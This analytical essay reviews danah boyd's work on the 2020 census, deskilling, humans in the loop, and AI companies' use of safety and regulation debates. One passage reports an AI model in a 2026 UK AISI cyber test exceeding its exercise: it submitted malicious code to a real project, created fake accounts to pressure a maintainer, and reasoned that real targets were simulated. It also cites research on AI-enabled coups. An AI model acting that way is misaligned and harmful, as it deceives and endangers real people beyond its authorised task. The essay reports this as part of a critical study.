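Users also had substantive complaints. In a 2021 study, Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues drew simulated voting districts from the bureau's test data. They found that the data undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts and made it harder to draw districts with equal populations. boyd and Sarathy objected that the study's benchmark, the published 2010 data, had errors of its own. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues replied in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2023) that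 they were evaluating a policy, and that a change of method can alter district maps even if neither data set is perfect. They also pointed out that swapping had left each block's total population unchanged. boyd and Sarathy's objection therefore fails for the 2010 population totals, which matched the bureau's own records, but it remains reasonable for figures on race, which swapping distorted.

It is less clear how much damage the final data did. The bureau reduced the noise after the test that Kenny and colleagues used, and *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of reconstructed Texas data, reported more optimistic findings about redistricting. States used the noisy figures to draw their maps.

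Bouk and boyd use an example from the 1920s to warn that people can exploit a sincere technical dispute even if they don't care about the technical question. Two scholars, Walter Willcox and Edward Huntington, disagreed about how to round fractions when dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Members of Congress who stood to lose from a new division used the disagreement as an excuse for delay, and the House went the decade without one. The rural, mostly native-born areas that were growing slowly kept seats they should have lost.

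### What makes data legitimate

boyd (2026), in *Data Are Made, Not Found*, tells the story of the 2020 census from inside the bureau, whose director had let her attend any meeting she wanted. She told Hendrix (2026), in *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, that she had arrived wanting to know what makes data legitimate, and that the director informed her that the bureau had been working on that for 230 years. Her answer lies in institutions more than in accuracy. For decades, politicians and data users have made demands on the bureau while removing the money, time and staff that support it, as players pull blocks from a Jenga tower. Anyone who wants trustworthy data must protect the people who produce it.

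That is a persuasive account of how a census can fail, but it doesn't fully answer the problem boyd and Sarathy raised, because the bureau's own experts set off the privacy dispute. Even well-funded, independent statisticians could lose the confidence of people who don't accept their idea of a good number.

Shortly before the book appeared, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), dated 4 June, banned all "noise infusion" in new statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In her newsletter post *Today's Census News is a Big Deal*, boyd (2026) attributed the ban to the White House, but the order came from the department, which answers to the president. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban covers record swapping and synthetic data as well as differential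 privacy. Statisticians must instead publish coarser figures, by rounding or grouping, or withhold them as a last resort. Barry Johnson and Claire McKay Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, wrote that the order would move privacy protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census.

The department argues that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in its statistics, and the history of 2018 to 2021 gives that argument some support. But Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the department's spokesperson didn't respond when asked for examples of indiscriminate use. In the same report, John Abowd, who led the bureau's move to differential privacy, predicted that most political mapmakers would find the coarser data unusable. Users who had wanted noise-free data for every block may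 now get no data for some blocks. In PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five organisations of researchers and data users objected that the order would mean less privacy, less usable data, or both. By August the order had indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, the bureau's large annual survey, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026). The bureau plans to show a test version of its 2030 method in mid-2027.

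### The junior lawyer

Expertise can also disappear without any order from above, when machines take over the tasks through which people acquire it. In her April 2023 essay *Deskilling on the Job*, boyd divided the debate about AI and work into *Camp Automation*, which expects machines to replace workers, and *Camp Augmentation*, which expects machines to help them. She complained that neither camp pays enough attention to how workers become skilled. In 2026 she and her co-authors went further and called the debate on job loss a decoy.

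Junior lawyers spend years on dull work such as reading piles of documents, and from it they learn what a bad contract looks like. A law firm that gives this work to an AI saves money, and its senior lawyers may do better work than before. But if the firm stops hiring juniors, or hires them only to approve the AI's output, it may have trouble finding capable partners fifteen years later.

In the blog post *"Deskilling" and AI as a Tool*, a writer on education who otherwise sympathised with boyd called deskilling "sort of a non sequitur" and couldn't see why automating complex skills would leave nobody highly skilled. Since Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), sociologists have mostly used the word for employers splitting a craft into simple tasks that cheaper workers can do. boyd instead means a loss of practice, and her conclusion also assumes that firms won't replace the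 training they remove, for instance by giving juniors practice cases. That assumption is plausible, because a firm that pays to train a lawyer may lose them to a rival that didn't.

There is now some evidence on how losing practice affects skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. That fell to 22.4 percent in the examinations they did without AI during the three months afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

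Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), research done at Anthropic, reports a randomised experiment closer to the junior lawyer's situation. In it, 52 mostly junior programmers had to use a software library they didn't know, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and the assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. The lower scores support boyd's worry, but participants who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who just took its code, which suggests a remedy. A short quiz can't show whether the gap would last through a career.

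### Humans in the loop

When an automated system might make serious mistakes, companies and lawmakers often propose keeping a *human in the loop*, someone who can check its decisions and take over. The county judge who receives a risk score is an example. boyd distrusts this safeguard, so in 2025 she called for testing it like any other intervention. The human may have too little time, information or practice to correct the machine, and still be blamed for its mistakes.

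Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, this person protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, and decided that Uber was not criminally liable.

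boyd's favourite illustration is aviation, following Elish's research. Regulators kept pilots in charge of increasingly automated aircraft so that they could step in when the machine failed. In boyd's telling, most pilots who had to step in couldn't save the plane, and routine flying left them steadily less able to. Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 after geese disabled both engines, serves as the exception.

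The general claim about pilots does not hold. Crashes leave detailed reports, but few people hear about a pilot who corrects the autopilot and lands normally. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded in 2013 that pilots frequently deal with risks before they become accidents, and that the whole system relies on their doing so. Flying also became far safer as cockpits became more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control account for some of the improvement, but death rates this low would be unlikely if pilots usually failed as a safeguard.

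Flight 1549 is also a poor example of a lone expert making up for a machine. All 155 people on board survived, and the National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 report credited the decisions and teamwork of both pilots, along with the cabin crew, the rescuers nearby and the luck of having a plane equipped for flights over water. Sullenberger also started the auxiliary power unit early, which kept the electricity on and the plane's automated protection against stalling working.

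The narrower claim about skill has better support. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying largely intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental work that the computers usually did for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. In 2009, a few months after Sullenberger landed on the Hudson, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The crew misread the stall that followed, and 228 people died.

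Airlines maintain their pilots' readiness by sending crews back to simulators to rehearse failures, and a captain has the authority to overrule the machine. A clerk who approves an AI's decision every twenty seconds usually has neither that practice nor that authority.

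## Power, safety and regulation: the 2026 argument that AI debates serve the companies

The clerk's employer decides how long she has for each decision, and bought the system from a company that built it with investors' money. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026), by Janet Vertesi and boyd with Alex Taylor and Benjamin Shestakofsky, starts with the investors. Vertesi presented it in June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. She and boyd had helped write the paper on abstraction traps for the same conference in 2019. This time they argued that much of the work meant to hold AI companies to account was helping the companies. As boyd put it, nobody will create accountability by "futzing with the technical affordances", meaning by adjusting what the products let people do.

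### The Project of AI

The paper uses the term *Project of AI* for the effort of AI's funders and developers to build and keep networks of wealth and power. It takes the idea of *network-making power* from the sociologist Manuel Castells. Some people have this power because they can decide what a network is for, and others because they can connect networks that used to be separate. Castells and Amelia Arsenault studied Rupert Murdoch as an example, because he tied his newspapers and television channels to politicians and financiers in several countries.

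AI companies are connected by chips and data centres as well as money. In September 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Vertesi and colleagues call the people who arrange such deals *brokers*. They point out that regulators don't treat chips or data centre access as a currency, although companies trade them for partnerships.

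A *decoy* is a debate that seems to hold these companies to account but draws attention away from their power. The brokers needn't have started the debate, and sincere critics may keep it going. The paper describes five decoys.

The *ontological decoy* is the argument over what AI is, including whether a product is "really AI" or whether AI is the right tool for a task. Vertesi and colleagues think the term's vagueness benefits the brokers, who can apply it to almost anything, and note that small companies relabel their software "AI" to attract money.

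The *inevitability decoy* is the argument over when the promised future will arrive. boyd had argued much of this before. The paper adds that a missed date does little damage, since religious movements also survive on promises without a firm date. It also criticises companies and researchers who invite local people to help design a system, because people who discuss how to make it less biased have usually lost the chance to discuss whether anyone should build it.

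With the *disruption decoy*, people argue over how many jobs AI will destroy while, the authors say, companies use AI as an excuse for ordinary restructuring and move work to countries where labour is cheap. They add that the industry itself dislikes being disrupted. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in 2025, American brokers tried to shut it out. Economists could check the claim about layoffs by comparing a company's announcements with its hiring abroad.

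Blix and Glimmer make a related argument about wages in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*. An employer can hold pay down by threatening to replace workers, even with an AI that does the job badly, just as cheap furniture took customers from better furniture. So proving that the AI is mediocre doesn't protect anyone's pay. But Vertesi and colleagues go too far when they compare close study of AI at work to cataloguing deck chairs on the *Titanic*, because answering boyd's own question about how junior lawyers learn requires that kind of study.

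### Safety as a decoy

Debates about AI safety cover whether systems are reliable, whether their behaviour reflects human values and whether a superintelligent system would destroy humanity. Vertesi and colleagues object that these debates leave out who owns the systems. In their account, the brokers present superintelligence as both inevitable and deadly, and conclude that responsible people must build it first. The companies then present themselves as those people. OpenAI continued building AI systems after writing in 2023 that it would "operate as if these risks are existential".

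Their other main example is Anthropic, most of whose founders had left OpenAI because they thought it took existential risk too lightly. Safety then helped distinguish Anthropic's products from OpenAI's. In early 2026 Anthropic publicly resisted removing humans from weapons decisions, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured the public that the US Department of War would follow his company's "safety principles". The authors conclude that "safety" can mean whatever a given audience wants to hear. They also complain that the people judging the existential risk will suffer least from AI's other effects.

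Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* similarly argues that "safe AI" lets politicians please both people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about catastrophe, without addressing the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable.

boyd had earlier evidence of how companies absorb criticism. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and boyd interviewed the staff whom technology companies put in charge of ethics. They found that these "ethics owners" had to fit their work to beliefs their employers already held, such as faith in technical fixes, in merit and in the market. That makes it hard to argue for anything that would cost the company a profitable product.

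The warnings could be true even if the companies profit from them. The paper acknowledges that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were writing about dangerous superintelligence long before OpenAI existed, so the companies' profits can't explain where the idea came from, though they may explain why it spread. Anthropic's position on weapons also hurt the company, because the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. The complaint that AI makes some people suffer more than others is fair for most of its harms, but human extinction would kill the companies' owners too.

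A study of ownership alone would miss what happened in a July 2026 test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported in October that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

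Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the exercise to find out why. The model's written reasoning often treated the targets as part of the simulation, on grounds that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. Knowing who owns Anthropic would not have revealed any of this, because it required examining the model, the kind of technical work that the paper treats as a distraction.

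AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Cyber Daily reported that staff had also misconfigured the tasks, leaving no apparent solution, and hadn't thought they needed to forbid the models to deceive people. Vertesi and colleagues write that safety always comes down to organisations and their resources. The organisation did contribute here, but the same mistakes would have been harmless with a model that stayed within the exercise.

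### Companies that ask for regulation

For decades technology executives told Congress that regulation would harm innovation. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the developers of powerful models. Vertesi and colleagues call this the *regulatory decoy*, because people argue over whether to regulate AI and overlook that a company that helps write the rules can use them to strengthen its position. Vertesi and colleagues compare Altman to the railway owners who helped write laws that burdened their newer competitors.

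Altman's later conduct gives them some support, because he seems to have favored regulation in general more than specific rules. Within days of the hearing, he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, and then withdrew the threat. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be "disastrous".

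The companies have also fought safety laws aimed at themselves, which is harder to explain with this theory. California's bill SB 1047 (2024) would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Unlike the railway laws, it spared small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after winning changes. The governor vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

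The companies and their leaders have also funded opposing sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a political fund that attacked the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour such laws. Large companies evidently distinguish between rules that help them and rules that don't. The idea of a regulatory decoy therefore describes some proposals well, but each proposal needs to be examined separately.

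A plan by the leading AI laboratories to limit themselves would largely fit the description. For example, they might propose a series of capability limits and require a laboratory to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They might measure capability by *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words.

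Perplexity does not show who owns a model or what an employer does with it. The leading companies would also be setting their own limits, and a shared limit could spare them the cost of outspending one another. But a ceiling would bind the leaders first and give smaller rivals time to catch up, which is the reverse of what the railway owners wanted. Perplexity would also be a doubtful measure because further training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Anyone who wanted to stop the companies from choosing a convenient measure would need this technical objection.

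### What boyd wants the law to target

boyd's objection to regulating technology by its effects goes back to a bill about teenagers. The Kids Online Safety Act, which two US senators introduced in 2022, would give social media platforms a *duty of care*. In the December 2023 version, they had to take "reasonable measures" in their design to prevent and mitigate harms to minors, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders and bullying. Angel and boyd (2024), in *Techno-legal Solutionism*, gave that name to laws that order companies to fix social harms by redesigning products. Schools have had every reason to stop bullying for generations, and they haven't managed it. A platform can remove an advertisement, but it can't make other children include a lonely girl.

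Angel and boyd objected to only some design rules. Another part of the same bill told platforms to limit videos that play automatically and restrict sharing of a child's location. They compared such requirements to seatbelts, which a carmaker can install and an inspector can check. The duty of care, they wrote, was more like ordering carmakers to prevent every accident. They also feared how politicians would use the duty. The bill didn't authorise an agency to write binding rules on what counted as reasonable, which left much to state attorneys general, some of whom might decide that material for gay and transgender teenagers caused anxiety.

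The political danger is real, but the comparison with accidents is unfair. A company that must take reasonable measures doesn't have to succeed every time. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a US appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in a crash, even though carmakers rarely cause the crash. Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms* quotes a passage in which boyd herself distinguishes risks from harms and says that regulation can reduce some risks without eliminating them. A duty of care that did only that could be worth having. The better argument against it is that nobody can measure depression the way engineers measure injuries in a crash test.

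Specific rules can also be easy to evade, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca from Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's research on teenagers. If a law defines an addictive feature precisely, she said, companies change the feature slightly and carry on, so she prefers a more flexible duty of care. The senators' bill returned to Congress in 2025, according to All Tech Is Human's *Online Safety Regulation*, and *Nerd Harder* (2025) extends the criticism to child-safety laws from California to Brussels.

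In the 2026 paper, Vertesi, boyd and their co-authors apply the same criticism to the EU's AI Act. They say it regulates AI as a technology, relies on companies to correct complex harms through better products, and in many cases lets companies assess the risks of their own systems. This description leaves out the act's outright bans on some uses, such as social scoring. Such bans are close to what Angel and boyd recommended.

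Vertesi and colleagues prefer the approach of another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates companies because of their position in the market. It names certain very large companies "gatekeepers" and restricts how they deal with the businesses and users who depend on them. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a rival's in its search results. The act fits AI imperfectly, because the version the EU adopted in 2022 covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but doesn't list AI models as a category. Vertesi and colleagues also admit that the EU mainly hopes to help European companies build a rival Project of AI.

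boyd and her co-authors want regulation to reach the money because they think that companies can slip out of almost any other category. Uber avoided taxi rules by calling itself a "transportation network company". Nor do they expect much from pressure on chief executives, who answer to boards on which investors sit. They suggest stronger antitrust enforcement, a higher tax on capital gains and an end to the loopholes that let investors hoard wealth.

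The paper covers these remedies in a single sentence, but they need more explanation. A founder with $10 billion of shares that cost almost nothing owes no US capital gains tax until they are sold. Selling them all would incur about $2 billion in tax at a 20 percent rate and about $4 billion at 40 percent. The higher rate gives the founder another reason to keep the shares, and with them control of the company. If the founder keeps them until death, the heirs can usually sell without paying tax on the gain made before then. Closing that loophole may therefore matter more than raising the rate.

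Antitrust law can also hinder efforts to develop AI cautiously. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit filed that September accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. An agreement to be careful may look much like an agreement to stop competing. Anyone who wants both stricter antitrust enforcement and a slower race will have to decide who may approve such agreements.

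### What could count against the thesis

Vertesi and colleagues come close to saying that every criticism supports the Project of AI. They write that even attention to biased algorithms and chatbot-assisted suicide is part of the Project, although they call those harms reprehensible. If every criticism does support the Project, no criticism can show that their thesis is wrong. They also write that fairness in one algorithm "means little" beside the inequality around it, but it matters a good deal to a defendant whom a judge has jailed because of a faulty score.

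If safety works as a decoy, people who hear about existential risk should worry less about other problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Although the experiments didn't measure concern about corporate power and can't show how legislators divide their time, they count against the simplest version of the claim.

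A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 may provide another test. Four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs cite recent cyberattacks by AI agents and use the executives' own warnings as evidence against the companies. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write. They quote the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

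The plaintiffs believe the companies' warnings but reject the claim that unsafe AI is inevitable. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their objection that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable, an objection boyd could have made. Proponents of the decoy thesis might answer that the suit still advertises how powerful the technology is. But a court order to stop would harm the companies far more than the publicity would help them. If the warnings lead to such an order, they will have served as evidence against the companies. If the judge dismisses the case and executives keep issuing warnings while raising money, the decoy thesis will look stronger.

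The paper has its own trouble with determinism. It says both that "the game is rigged" and that "The future is not inevitable." These are compatible, because a rigged game may only shift the odds. The problem is the paper's account of how the network escapes control. It says that when someone regulates one part, the rest re-forms elsewhere, and that when an outsider releases a free model, the large companies may absorb it. By the same reasoning, antitrust enforcement should fail too, because it also acts on one part at a time. The paper needs to explain what a successful intervention would look like and how anyone would recognise it.

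Some safety researchers share their concern about power. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use privacy tools, evaluations and alignment techniques to influence the law as well as to make systems safer. Both researchers list their address as a Berkeley centre that works on the control of advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a more extreme danger. A person who seizes power has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI could do their work, the few people who controlled it might not need anyone else's consent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that ordinary people could lose influence without a coup, as governments and companies depend less on their labour and taxes.

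These arguments depend on how capable AI becomes, a question that Vertesi and colleagues set aside. They write that the networks of power will have the greatest lasting impact, rather than the abilities of "an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator". But an owner whose system can replace a law firm or an army's clerks has more power than one whose system can only write advertisements. Tracking how much power the brokers are gathering will therefore require continuing to measure what their systems can do.
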